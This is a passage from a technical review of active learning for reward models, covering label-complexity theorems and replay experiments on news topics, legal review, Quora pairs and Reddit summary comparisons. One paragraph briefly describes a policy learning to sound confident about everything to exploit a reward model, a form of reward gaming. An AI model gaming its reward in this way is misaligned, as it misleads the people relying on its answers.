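*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed that factor from the leading term. For every class of predictor, its algorithm has a smaller leading term than randomly chosen labels do, by a factor proportional to v. This settled a question that had been open for two decades. But the leading term dominates only when e is far below v, so a developer with a small label budget may not see the benefit. Finding the best questions can also be computationally hard. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within a certain logarithmic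 factor of the smallest possible number of labels.

### Noise that does less damage

In the worst case, the raters' inconsistency is concentrated on items where their answers are close to a coin flip. If no such items exist, a condition known as Massart noise, larger savings are possible again. In the earlier length cutoff example, if each reply is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the program can put each of its ten questions to seven raters and accept the majority answer. A majority of seven is wrong about 0.3 per cent of the time, so 70 labels find the cutoff with a failure risk below 3 per cent. The raters must make their mistakes independently, so asking one person seven times would probably not work.

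Tsybakov noise is a weaker condition that allows some labels to be nearly random but limits how common they are. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) proves that, under this condition, active learning needs fewer labels than random choice for every class of finite dimension, except at extreme noise settings.

Preference comparisons don't fit these conditions well. A policy often writes two answers of similar quality to the same prompt, which makes the choice between them close to a coin flip. One remedy is to let the predictor decline to answer. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) gives an algorithm that abstains only on items close to a coin flip and recovers the exponential saving, because it does not keep requesting labels for questions that have no clear answer. That would suit a filter that can pass hard cases to a person, but a reward model has to score every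 output that the policy writes.

### Correcting for the choice of labels

Choosing labels has a side effect: the training set no longer resembles the pool. Suppose the pool holds 900 pairs of short answers and 100 pairs of long ones. The program labels all the long pairs but only one short pair in ten, so long pairs make up 100 of its 190 labels. The developer then has to choose between two predictors:

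| | Error on long pairs | Error on short pairs | Error on the labelled set | Error on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor F | 30% | 5% | 18.2% | 7.5% |
| Predictor G | 10% | 12% | 10.9% | 11.8% |

G looks better on the labelled set, although F is better on the pool. Importance weighting corrects this by dividing each item's training penalty by the probability that the program would select it. Long pairs have a weight of 1 and short pairs a weight of 10, so each labelled short pair stands for ten in the pool. F's weighted error is then (30 × 1 + 4.5 × 10) / 1,000, or 7.5 per cent, which matches its error on the pool. The weights do not depend on the predictor, so a developer can reuse the same labels to judge a different reward model later.

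The correction requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. A rule that always takes the 20 highest-scoring items gives the rest no chance, and weighting can't correct for their missing labels. Very small chances are also a problem, because an item with a selection probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000, so one careless reply can dominate the estimate. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) shows that a weighted method can still save labels. If noise is low and the disagreement coefficient is bounded, the number of labels the method requests grows more slowly than the number of items it processes.

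The weights may have little effect on a large neural network, because a network that fits every training label almost perfectly has almost no penalty left for them to multiply. Importance weighting also makes the labelled items match the mix of items in the pool that the program drew from, which helps only if the predictor will later be used on similar items.

### A bound for comparisons

A Bradley-Terry reward model with fixed features is a logistic regression on feature differences. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that when such a model is correct, choosing which examples to label can require fewer labels than picking them at random, sometimes exponentially fewer.

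Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove a bound for a setting closer to RLHF. Prompts arrive one at a time from a fixed distribution, and the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For each prompt, their algorithm draws one output at random and picks as its rival the output with the largest optimistic advantage over it. It requests a label only if its uncertainty about the comparison exceeds a threshold. Ignoring logarithms and other constants, the total number of requests is at most

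d² / g²

where g is the smallest non-zero gap in reward between the best output for a prompt and any other output for that prompt.

With a threshold of Γ, the algorithm requests at most about d/Γ² labels, because each label reduces the uncertainty in one of d directions. Γ has to be about g/√d to separate the best output from the rest, which gives a bound of about d²/g² labels. This total does not grow with the number of prompts, so the algorithm eventually stops requesting labels. It also does not grow with the number of possible outputs, whereas the earlier bound that Ji and colleagues improve on grew with the cube of that number.

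For real models the bound is very loose. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for Mistral 7B, the base of the model that Ji and colleagues trained. With d = 4,096 and even a gap g of 1, d²/g² is about 17 million, while their dataset held about 62,000 comparisons. Halving the gap quadruples the bound. The algorithm also needs g as an input, and the researchers suggest trying several values if g is unknown. The theorem does not compare the algorithm with random choice at an equal number of labels, so it does not show that selection passes the first of the four tests.

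The theorem does not cover ADPO, the practical method that Ji and colleagues built for language models, as they acknowledge. ADPO requests labels for comparisons the model is unsure about and trains on the model's own guesses for the rest. With 32,000 labels it averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, against 58.66 for ordinary DPO with all 62,000. Without the guesses, the best of three versions scored 58.50 with 43,000 labels, while ordinary DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700. The gain therefore seems to come from the guesses, and there is no sign that selection alone saved labels. The benchmarks also test abilities such as mathematics and common sense, not what raters prefer.

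### A guarantee that depends on the problem

A bound like d²/g² covers the hardest problem of a given size. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* instead gives a guarantee that adjusts to the pairs at hand. The task is to name the true winner of every pair in a fixed, finite set, with a small allowed chance of failure. The leading term in the number of labels is proportional to

ρ* = min over λ of max over pairs of s² / (η·Δ)²

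Here λ is the share of labels that goes to each pair, η·Δ is a pair's true score gap, and s² is the variance of the estimated gap, which depends on λ. The formula divides the labels so that the pair whose winner is hardest to establish becomes as easy as possible.

In the paper's simplest example, each of d pairs tests a separate feature. All the gaps are 1 except the last, which is a small ε. A G-optimal method keeps labelling all the pairs about equally often until the last pair's winner is clear, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. Choosing pairs at random would spread the labels in much the same way. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule drops each pair once its winner is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the G-optimal method needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, before constants and logarithms.

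Zhao and Jun also prove that no method can do much better on the leading term. Their lower bound applies to any strategy that meets the same standard of accuracy on every problem of this kind. The distance between the two bounds depends on the largest true score gap in the set. When that gap is 3, ρ* is at most 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. When it is 5, that limit rises to about 19 times.

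The remaining terms are far from practical. For a synthetic test with 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula requires more than three million labels in the algorithm's warm-up phase, whereas the version that Zhao and Jun ran used 75. The proof also requires a second set of labels. The algorithm chooses pairs based on earlier labels, which invalidates the usual formula for the margin of error, so it has raters label all the chosen pairs again and fits the final reward model only to the new labels.

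They tested their greedy rule, which has no such overhead, on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They kept a small language model, Gemma 2, frozen and trained only a linear layer on top, adding 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the model predicted held-out preferences more accurately when the greedy rule chose which comparisons to label than when they were chosen at random or by any of four other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then fell behind, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

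Zhao and Jun then used the reward models to pick the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models, used in place of human raters, favoured the greedy rule's picks at all three label budgets, although some of the margins were within statistical error. This experiment tests more than how well the reward models predict recorded labels. But the answers came from a fixed model, and picking one of eight exploits a reward model's mistakes much less than training a policy does.

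### When the policy trains on the predictor

These theorems differ in how much the items can change. Zhao and Jun's guarantee covers only the pairs in the original set, so it does not extend to answers the policy generates later. Ji and colleagues let the policy change but fix the distribution of prompts.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) goes furthest and lets an adversary choose every item. Its program keeps track of all the functions that still fit the earlier labels well enough, and requests a label whenever one of them differs enough from its current prediction to put the verdict in doubt. If the rater's true judgement is one of the functions under consideration, it will almost certainly still be on the list, and a wrong prediction will differ from it. The program should therefore request a label when it makes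 a confident mistake like the one on pair C, where all four committee members agreed and were wrong.

So active learning can still work when the outputs change, but the adversary increases the number of labels needed. That number grows with the number of items on which the human judgement is close to a coin flip. It also grows with the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of items in which functions that agree on all the earlier items can still disagree on the next one. The program must also be able to request a label as each new item arrives. A developer who collects all the labels first and then trains a policy against a frozen reward model can't do this.

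Choosing which items to label can also prepare a predictor for some kinds of shift in the data. In *Provably Neural Active Learning Succeeds via Prioritizing Perplexing Samples*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyse a two-layer network that learns from items with either a common, strong feature or a rare, weak one. They prove that both uncertainty sampling and a rule that favours variety pick out items with the rare feature. The network then has a low error on test sets where that feature is common, whereas random choice leaves a large error. But the pool must contain enough of the rare items, and a policy may produce features that appear nowhere in it.

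Other assumptions hold less well as training goes on. If the policy improves, its answers to a prompt may become closer in quality, which shrinks g and raises the bound of Ji and colleagues. Developers usually retrain the whole reward model, which changes the features that the theorems treat as fixed. Zhao and Jun froze the features to avoid this. The proofs also assume that one unchanging reward function underlies every label, but raters may join or leave, or become stricter as answers improve.

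The assumption most vulnerable to optimisation is that the reward model can represent the true reward. Sugiyama and Uchida (2026), in *Pool-based Active Learning as Noisy Lossy Compression*, derive lower limits on labels and error that include a term for the mismatch between a learning algorithm's built-in biases and the actual task. This mismatch may be small on an ordinary pool. But suppose a reward model can detect how confident an answer sounds but not whether it is correct. Rewarding confidence, like rewarding length, may predict the raters' choices well until a policy learns to sound confident about everything. Labels on the policy's confident errors would lower the reward for confident answers, including correct ones, and no further labels would enable this reward model to distinguish the correct answers from the errors.

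## Replays of recorded human labels on ordinary items

The proofs leave out constants, so researchers have to measure how many labels selection saves in practice. The cheapest way is a replay experiment, in which they take a dataset that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and reveal each one only when the selection rule picks that item. They can try many rules on the same items with the same number of labels, and repeat each run from different starting sets. Lewis and Gale's runs with two selection rules used about 200,000 labels, counting repeats, which would have been very expensive to collect live.

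### Rare news topics

Lewis and Gale took 371,454 titles from the Associated Press newswire, set aside 51,991 for testing and used the rest as the pool. Their classifier had to recognise ten topics, each covering between 7 and 49 titles in 10,000. Each run started with three labelled titles that belonged to the topic, then added four labelled titles at a time until it had 999.

They scored the classifiers by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the selected titles that belong to the topic) with recall (the share of the topic's titles that the classifier finds). On stories about Burma, 999 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling gave an F1 of 0.653, compared with 0.201 from labelling the titles most likely to belong to the topic. For most topics, random choice took 100,000 labels or more to match uncertainty sampling with fewer than 1,000, and in some cases it took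 500 times as many.

The 500-fold figure probably overstates the saving. Training on all 319,463 titles gave an F1 of only 0.464 for Burma, and the small chosen set beat the full set on six of the ten topics. More data should not make a classifier worse, and Lewis and Gale suspected that theirs kept too many words as features when the training set was large. A better classifier would probably have needed fewer random labels.

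The replay also supplied three starting titles without counting the labels needed to find them. For the rarest topic, someone drawing titles at random would have to read about 4,600 to find three. The random baseline received the same three titles, so the comparison is fair, but a real project would need some other way to find its first examples.

### Legal document review

Lawyers have a similar problem when a court case obliges them to hand over every document relevant to a request. In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2014) replayed eight such reviews, four of them from actual legal matters, on collections of about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents. They used a simulated rater that repeated the decisions of an earlier review, including its mistakes, and checked the results against a more careful set of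 judgements.

They compared three methods, all with training documents labelled in batches of 1,000. In continuous active learning, the reviewer always reads the documents that the classifier rates most likely to be relevant. The other two methods first train a classifier, one on documents the classifier is uncertain about and the other on random documents, and the reviewer then reads down the final ranking. The table shows how many thousands of documents the reviewer had to read, including those used for training, to find 75 per cent of the relevant ones.

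| Review | Share of documents that are relevant | Continuous active learning | Uncertainty sampling | Random training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Random training required about 1.8 to 16.5 times as much reading as continuous active learning. The difference was greatest in the three collections where relevant documents were rarest. The last two columns understate the reading needed in practice, because Cormack and Grossman used hindsight to pick the amount of training that led to the least reading. In review 201, stopping uncertainty sampling after 5,000 training documents meant reading 7,000 in all, but stopping after 2,000 meant reading 237,000.

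The active methods started from 1,000 documents found by a keyword search. Starting from 1,000 random documents instead made little difference in most of the reviews. But in review 203, only two of the random documents were relevant, and continuous active learning needed 637,000 documents instead of 6,000.

These savings do not carry over directly to a response predictor. The lawyers have to read the relevant documents anyway, so labelling one is useful even if it does not improve the classifier. Cormack and Grossman observed informally that uncertainty sampling did better than labelling the top-ranked documents when training stopped early. A developer training a reward model for outputs that do not exist yet also needs a good classifier. Someone searching a fixed set of outputs for harmful ones is closer to the lawyers' position.

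### One match in 300,000 pairs

*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) studied much rarer items in two tasks. The first was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. About one in 300,000 of the 38 billion pairs of training questions was a match. The second was to decide whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a given question, which was true of about one pair in 53,000.

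They measured average precision, which is 100 per cent if a model ranks every match above every other pair. For the Quora task, each method had 232,100 labels:

| Method | Matches found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1 | 2.8% |
| The most similar pairs, chosen once | 16,422 | 25.1% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 87,594 | 32.5% |

The second method used BERT, a pretrained language model, to measure similarity, and never updated its choices. Choosing among similar pairs accounts for most of the improvement over random choice. Updating the choices still saved many labels, since uncertainty sampling did slightly better with 16,640 labels than the fixed method did with all 232,100. On the Wikipedia task, with 16,640 labels each, random choice scored 1.3 per cent, the fixed method 8.2 per cent and uncertainty sampling 20.1 per cent.

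Nobody had labelled all 38 billion pairs of questions, so Mussmann and colleagues assumed that two questions did not match unless the recorded labels linked them. They then checked 50 pairs that the model trained by uncertainty sampling appeared to have matched by mistake, and only 32 per cent were real errors. The recorded labels had therefore understated the model's precision. At the threshold where the model finds a fifth of all matches, their estimate rose from 55 to 79 per cent.

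### Smaller gains on common categories

Selection helps less when every category is common. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, used four datasets of 3,775 to 10,662 short texts. The tasks included telling positive from negative reviews and sorting questions by subject. They tried three types of classifier with uncertainty sampling, query by committee and a version of BALD, and averaged each result over ten runs.

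When the same type of classifier chose the labels and learned from them, selection beat random choice in 60.9 per cent of the comparisons. A selection rule with no effect would win about half the time. The rule used also mattered a good deal. With a fifth of the pool labelled, one neural network classified questions with 76.1 per cent accuracy using random choice, 79.8 per cent using BALD and 73.7 per cent using query by committee.

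In three quarters of the settings, at least one rule beat random choice, but a developer would have to know which one before buying the labels. Lowell and colleagues point out that testing the rules first requires a large random sample, which uses up the labels a rule is meant to save. Even the choice of pretrained word vectors changed the results noticeably.

The selected labels were even less useful for training a different type of classifier from the one that chose them, and beat random labels in only 37.5 per cent of the comparisons. In the worst example, a network classifying product reviews had an accuracy of 74.1 per cent when trained on random labels and 65.2 per cent when trained on labels that a committee of another type of classifier had chosen.

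Mussmann and colleagues' results include a similar reversal. The model that had chosen the Quora pairs learned more from them than from a random sample with the same share of matches, scoring 32.5 per cent with the chosen pairs and 19.0 per cent with the random sample. A second model, built on the same pretrained network but comparing the questions differently, scored 8.9 per cent with the chosen pairs and 16.4 per cent with the random sample.

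Lowell and colleagues note that labelled data often stays in use after the model that selected it has been replaced. A developer who changes the base of a reward model every few months might therefore do better to choose comparisons at random, even if using the model to select them helped the first version.

Selection did, however, improve on random choice fairly consistently when the task was to find names of people, places and organisations in text, and the labels chosen by one model also helped another. With a tenth of the larger dataset labelled, one model's F1 rose from 0.738 to 0.755 when it chose the items itself and to 0.754 when another model chose them. Selection may have helped here because most words are not names, which makes the task more like finding rare topics.

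### Questions that a model cannot learn to answer

Selection can fail because a predictor stays uncertain no matter how many labels it gets. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection rules with five models that answer questions about photographs. They used four datasets, with pools of 4,000 to 900,000 questions. Overall, the rules did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse.

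To find out why, they trained a model on one of the full datasets and recorded its confidence in the correct answer throughout training. For 25 to 30 per cent of the questions, that confidence stayed low. Some of these questions required the model to read text in the picture or know what a symbol means. In another dataset, many were too vague, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

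The models had low confidence on questions they could not learn, so uncertainty sampling picked those questions. The models' predictions on them also varied between runs with different units switched off, so BALD picked them too. Both rules therefore used many of their early labels on these questions, while random choice picked them only in proportion to how common they were.

Karamcheti and colleagues then removed half the pool, mostly questions of this kind. On the remaining half, random choice needed up to two to three times as many labels as the selection rules to reach the same accuracy. Removing only a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped the selection rules less.

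A real project could not copy this step, because the researchers used every label in the pool to decide what to remove. But the result supports their explanation, which may also apply to reward models. If a reward model cannot do long division, its predictions may stay uncertain for pairs of answers that differ only in whether a division is right. A rule that selects uncertain pairs could keep sending these to raters without improving the model.

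### Small budgets call for typical items

The size of the budget can reverse the best choice of items. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain this with a model in which some items are easier to learn than others. Suppose 80 per cent of items are easy and the other 20 per cent take ten times as many labels to learn. With m₁ units of labels on easy items and m₂ on hard ones, let the error be

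0.8 e^(−m₁) + 0.2 e^(−0.1 m₂)

One unit is the number of labels that reduces the error on easy items by 63 per cent. The first labels on easy items reduce the total error 40 times as fast as labels on hard items, because the slopes are 0.8 for easy items and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for hard ones. When items are chosen at random, this advantage shrinks as the easy items are learned, and it disappears after a total of about 4.7 units. After that, extra labels reduce the total error more if they go to hard items.

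Hacohen and colleagues propose a rule, TypiClust, for small budgets. It groups images using features learned without labels, then requests a label for a typical image from each of the largest groups that have no labels yet. They tested it on datasets of everyday photographs, mostly with one to ten labels per category in each round. TypiClust beat random choice by a wide margin, while the uncertainty rules matched random choice or did worse. With larger budgets, TypiClust fell behind the other rules.

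A predictor with only a few labels may not be able to tell what it is unsure about, but better uncertainty estimates would not have solved the problem. Hacohen and colleagues trained a network on a whole labelled dataset and used its much better uncertainty estimates to choose images. A new network trained on the images the first network was most uncertain about did even worse than one trained with the usual uncertainty rules.

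Lewis and Gale's success with fewer than 1,000 labels does not contradict this. Their topics were so rare that the titles the classifier was unsure about were a good place to look for examples. Each category of photographs was common enough that examples turned up in a random selection.

A developer still has to guess whether a project has passed the number of labels at which a different selection rule becomes better, because what counts as a small number of labels depends on the task. The range between small and large is usually short, according to *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), so in most cases one rule can choose a whole batch.

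### Predicting one expert's answers

Most of these datasets record one accepted answer per item, which may differ from the answer a particular person would give. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) considers a system that must predict where one expert will be right. Such a system might diagnose some chest X-rays itself and pass the others to a radiologist. The total error includes the system's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the radiologist's mistakes on the rest.

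Suppose the system misreads 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and 80 of these errors fall among 200 images of one difficult kind. If the radiologist misreads 5 per cent of that kind, sending all 200 to the radiologist leaves 20 errors by the system and 10 by the radiologist. Whether to send them depends mainly on how well the radiologist reads those 200 images, so answers about the other 800 are less useful.

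Charusaie and colleagues propose an active learning method that queries an expert on selected cases to learn where the expert makes mistakes. Selection is needed because, under their bounds for learning without it, halving the acceptable error more than quadruples the number of cases the expert must label.

Training the diagnostic system on existing X-rays first, and learning when to defer afterwards, requires fewer expert labels because the first step can use X-rays the expert has not labelled. But it can waste the system's limited capacity on cases the expert would handle well. Charusaie and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this raises the error rate of a classifier of dimension d by at least 1/(d + 1), or about 9 percentage points when d is 10.

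To test a method that predicts one person's judgements, a replay needs a dataset that records who gave each answer. Many crowd-labelled datasets keep only the majority vote, which hides the differences between people that the method would have to learn.

### Asking for rankings

A project can also save labels by asking raters a different kind of question. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, trained a classifier to tell words with positive associations from words with negative ones. In one version, a simulated rater labelled single words. In another, the rater picked the most positive or most negative of four words and labelled it. In the third, the rater ranked four words and marked where the positive ones ended. In all three, the program chose which words to ask about.

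The researchers also timed people answering such questions, so it is possible to compare the total time needed to reach 75 per cent accuracy:

| Question | Number needed | Seconds per question | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 |
| Pick one of four and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 |
| Rank four words | 191 | 17.3 | 55 |

Ranking reduces the number of interactions by 85 per cent but the time by only about 42 per cent. Picking one word takes slightly less time in total than ranking, even though it needs more than twice as many questions. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore tested a program that maximises the expected information per second, and report that it reduced the time by more than 57 per cent compared with active labelling of single words.

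Choosing the words well accounts for only part of the 85 per cent reduction. In the same set of experiments, the classifier needed 315 rankings with random words and 196 with selected words, so selection reduced the number by 38 per cent. The rest of the reduction came from asking for rankings instead of labels.

The simulated rater drew its score for each word from a bell curve with the same average and spread as real people's scores for that word. Its answers therefore varied, but did not reflect fatigue or changing standards. The method was also much less accurate on a matter of taste, namely whether people would find a landscape photograph more beautiful than the median one. With labels alone, it did not reach 65 per cent accuracy within 2,000 questions, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

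### What a replay leaves out

A replay can compare selection rules fairly on a fixed pool, but the pool contains only items that existed when the labels were recorded. If a rule's choice of items to label would have changed the outputs a policy produced, the replay leaves out those new outputs. A rule may therefore do well in a replay and still choose poorly as the policy changes.

A recorded label also stays the same no matter when the program looks it up. Cormack and Grossman point out that a real reviewer's decisions can depend on the order of the documents and on how many of the recent ones were relevant. They suspect that this would help continuous active learning, because the reviewer would see relevant documents early and learn what to look for. With preference comparisons, the order could instead hurt active selection if the rule gives raters many near-ties in a row and they start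 to answer carelessly.

A live project with several raters also has to divide the work and settle disagreements. The questionnaire for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) covers both, among other practical issues.

Live reviews avoid some of these problems, but they are expensive to compare. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2024) compared two active learning tools that human assessors used on the same documents in an Irish court case. It measured each tool's recall, precision, effort and cost per relevant document. Since both tools used active learning, the comparison does not measure the saving over random choice.

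Replays also make it easy to tune a method with labels that a real project would not have. Suppose a developer wants to detect, with 95 per cent confidence, a 2-point difference in accuracy between two predictors that disagree on 10 per cent of items. This takes about 960 labelled test items, which could be more than the whole label budget. Researchers running a replay already have those labels and can use them to choose the rule, the batch size and the stopping point.

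Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, reduced the need for tuning by removing the settings that depended on the topic or dataset. Their later version needs only a short query, a topic description or one relevant document to start.

### When selection is likely to help

Pretraining could reduce the benefit of selection, because a predictor that already represents text well may need few labels, however they are chosen. It can also make selection easier. Mussmann and colleagues used BERT to find the first likely matches among billions of pairs, and TypiClust depends on features learned without labels. Yet in one of Karamcheti and colleagues' tests, a pretrained model did worse with selected questions than with random ones. The models in these studies range from a 1994 word-based classifier to networks such as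 BERT, and none is a large language model of the kind developers now turn into reward models.

Rarity is a better guide, since selection saved the most labels where very few items had the answer "yes". Preference comparisons have no such rare answer. If a developer shows the two outputs in random order, the first wins about half the time, so a random sample contains plenty of both answers. It is therefore more realistic to expect modest results, like those on Lowell and colleagues' common categories, than a 500-fold saving.

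Selection could still save many labels when the outputs of interest are rare, for example if very few prompts lead a model to give dangerous instructions. The developer would first need some way to find a few of these cases.

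## Replays of recorded preference comparisons

Two studies that reached opposite conclusions about active learning replayed the same human judgements. Stiennon and colleagues collected them for a 2020 paper on training models to write summaries. Raters read a Reddit post and picked the better of two machine-written summaries. The set has 92,858 comparisons for training, 33,083 for tuning and 50,719 for testing. It also has 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles, which can show whether a reward model trained on Reddit posts works on other text.

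### No gain on summaries of Reddit posts

As far as Gleave and Irving knew in 2022, nobody had used a fine-tuned language model to choose which outputs people should judge. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. They also hoped that a smaller dataset could be better. An earlier project had collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that copied the first sentences of each article, apparently because hurried raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

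Gleave and Irving gave each method in their replay 4,096 labels and a reward model with 417 million parameters. For every label, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one with the highest score. The scoring rules they tried were uncertainty sampling, Thompson sampling and the variance of a committee's predictions. Over five runs, none of these rules led to significantly better predictions than random choice. The result was the same after 1,024 labels, and also on the news summaries.

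Picking the best of 16 comparisons is fairly weak selection. On average, the chosen comparison ranks above about 94 per cent of the pool, but only 15 per cent of the picks come from the top 1 per cent. Gleave and Irving also warn that a program that could form new pairs of summaries might find more informative ones, so their replay may understate the benefit of active learning.

### Disagreement as a guide to error

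There were three possible causes. The committee's disagreement might have been a poor measure of what it had yet to learn, or the rules might have used a good measure badly. The comparisons might also have been about equally informative, in which case no rule could have done much better than random choice.

Gleave and Irving addressed the first cause in a test with a simulated rater. They measured the committee's error on each pair as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its prediction and the rater's probability. If the rater would choose each summary half the time and the committee predicts 50 per cent, the error is zero. The measure therefore separates the rater's inconsistency from gaps in what the committee has learned.

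The rank correlation between disagreement and error was weak, at most 0.36. If both quantities follow bell curves, picking the comparison with the largest error from 16 random ones would give an error about 1.8 standard deviations above average. Picking the one with the most disagreement would give only about 0.7 with a committee of 42, and about 0.5 with a committee of three.

Gleave and Irving concluded that poor uncertainty estimates were largely to blame. They doubted the variance rule itself was at fault, because it had helped Christiano and colleagues in about three quarters of their Atari and robot tasks. But Gleave and Irving had tested only one fairly narrow task, so they could not rule out that all its comparisons were roughly equally informative.

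Gleave and Irving blamed toss-ups for the failure of uncertainty sampling, and suspected that the committee rules failed because the members were too alike. They extrapolated from their results that a committee of thousands might be good enough. One way to get that many members is to train a network that generates each member's weights from random noise.

### A third fewer labels from more varied posts

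In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the problem to redundancy. The training set covers only about 14,000 posts, with between six and seven comparisons per post. They replayed it using BALD, the mutual information rule, to select the 320 highest-scoring comparisons in each round. Only about 70 per cent of the posts in a typical batch were distinct, and BALD picked some posts more than ten times in its first batch.

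Their own rule, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for posts unlike those that already have labels. With the settings they chose, the score of a comparison is

I + 0.01 × [log D − ψ(n + 1)]

Here I is the mutual information. D is twice the distance from the post to its 13th nearest neighbour, measured in a language model's internal representation, so it is larger for unusual posts. The count of chosen posts within D/2 of the post is n. The digamma function, ψ, grows more slowly as its argument increases, so the first label near a post lowers the score of the post's other comparisons by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by about 0.003. The program updates n after every pick, so these reductions apply before the batch is full.

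Melo and colleagues froze a language model with 7 billion parameters and trained a committee of small networks on top of it, using up to about 24,000 labels. On the Reddit test set, BAL-PM needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection, while BALD alone did no better than random. The reduction was about the same with frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

On the news summaries, the saving was 68 per cent, and BALD alone also beat random choice. The reward models had learned only from Reddit comparisons, and the news set served only as a test.

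Removing either part of the score made the results worse. Replacing mutual information with total uncertainty also made them much worse, which supports Gleave and Irving's explanation of why uncertainty sampling failed. According to Melo and colleagues, two raters typically agree on only 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons like these, so a rule that favours total uncertainty will often pick comparisons with no clear winner.

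A reward model trained on the 24,000 labels BAL-PM chose was about as good as one trained on all 92,858. If BAL-PM's 33 per cent saving over random choice held at that point, random choice would have needed about 36,000 labels. Dropping labels at random would therefore have achieved most of the reduction, saving about 57,000 labels, and BAL-PM saved a further 12,000. At five minutes each, those 12,000 labels would take 1,000 hours. Selection took little compute, since each experiment ran in about a day on one graphics processor once the language model had processed the pool.

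A real project might save fewer labels, because Melo and colleagues used the 33,083 tuning comparisons to decide when to stop training and to choose their rule's settings. That is more comparisons than the rule selected for training. Training with random choice also used the tuning comparisons to decide when to stop, but random choice has no settings to tune. The weight on the bonus does not need to be very precise, since values ten times larger or smaller still worked well.

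### Why the two replays disagree

Redundancy explains BALD's failure in batches of 320, but it fits Gleave and Irving's experiment less well because they drew a new set of 16 comparisons for every label. The same post would rarely have come up many times in a row.

More likely, their test could not detect a saving of this size. Their 417-million-parameter model predicted 61.8 per cent of the raters' choices when trained on the whole dataset, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points over five runs. If each doubling of the labels adds 1 point of accuracy, a method that needs a third fewer labels would score only about 0.6 points higher with the same number of labels, which is well within that margin.

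Melo and colleagues used a more sensitive measure, the average logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to each rater's choice. This measure is higher when the model assigns the chosen summary a probability of 0.9 rather than 0.6, whereas accuracy counts both predictions as correct. The two studies are therefore compatible. Gleave and Irving's result makes a very large saving unlikely for the rules they tried, but not a saving of a third.

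The 33 per cent saving may also depend on how Stiennon and colleagues built their dataset. If every post had the same number of comparisons, 14,000 random labels would cover only about two thirds of the 14,000 posts, so a rule that favours new posts could improve on random selection by covering many more. A developer who collects one comparison per prompt already gets a different prompt with each label. BAL-PM would still favour unusual prompts over typical ones, but it would probably save fewer labels.

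### Varied pairs, with another model as the judge

Shen and colleagues also looked for variety, but in the differences between the two answers, not the prompts. Their D-optimal rules favour a set of pairs that differ in many ways and whose outcomes are not too predictable. They compared these rules with others in a small experiment on points in a plane, where the true reward had two peaks. D-optimal selection compared many points with a few shared anchor points. Uncertainty sampling picked points with similar rewards, much as random choice did, and the largest-gap rule kept comparing extreme points with many others.

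In the main experiments, three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answered prompts from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model supplied all the labels, so this was not a replay of human judgements. In each round, a rule selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from the answers to 500 random prompts.

Shen and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on new prompts with 500 answers each. They measured how closely each model's ranking of the answers matched the judge's, and how highly the judge scored the answer that the model ranked first. The second test is demanding because one badly overrated answer among the 500 is enough to make the model pick the wrong one.

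The two D-optimal rules did best on both tests, and their results varied less between runs than those of the other methods. They also worked better with smaller batches, because the program could retrain the predictor more often. The predictor was a small network, so retraining it on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes.

All the methods improved when the program could also compare answers to different prompts, and uncertainty sampling improved most. This may not carry over to human raters, who may have no clear basis for choosing between, say, a joke and tax advice. The judge doesn't have this problem because it scores each answer separately.

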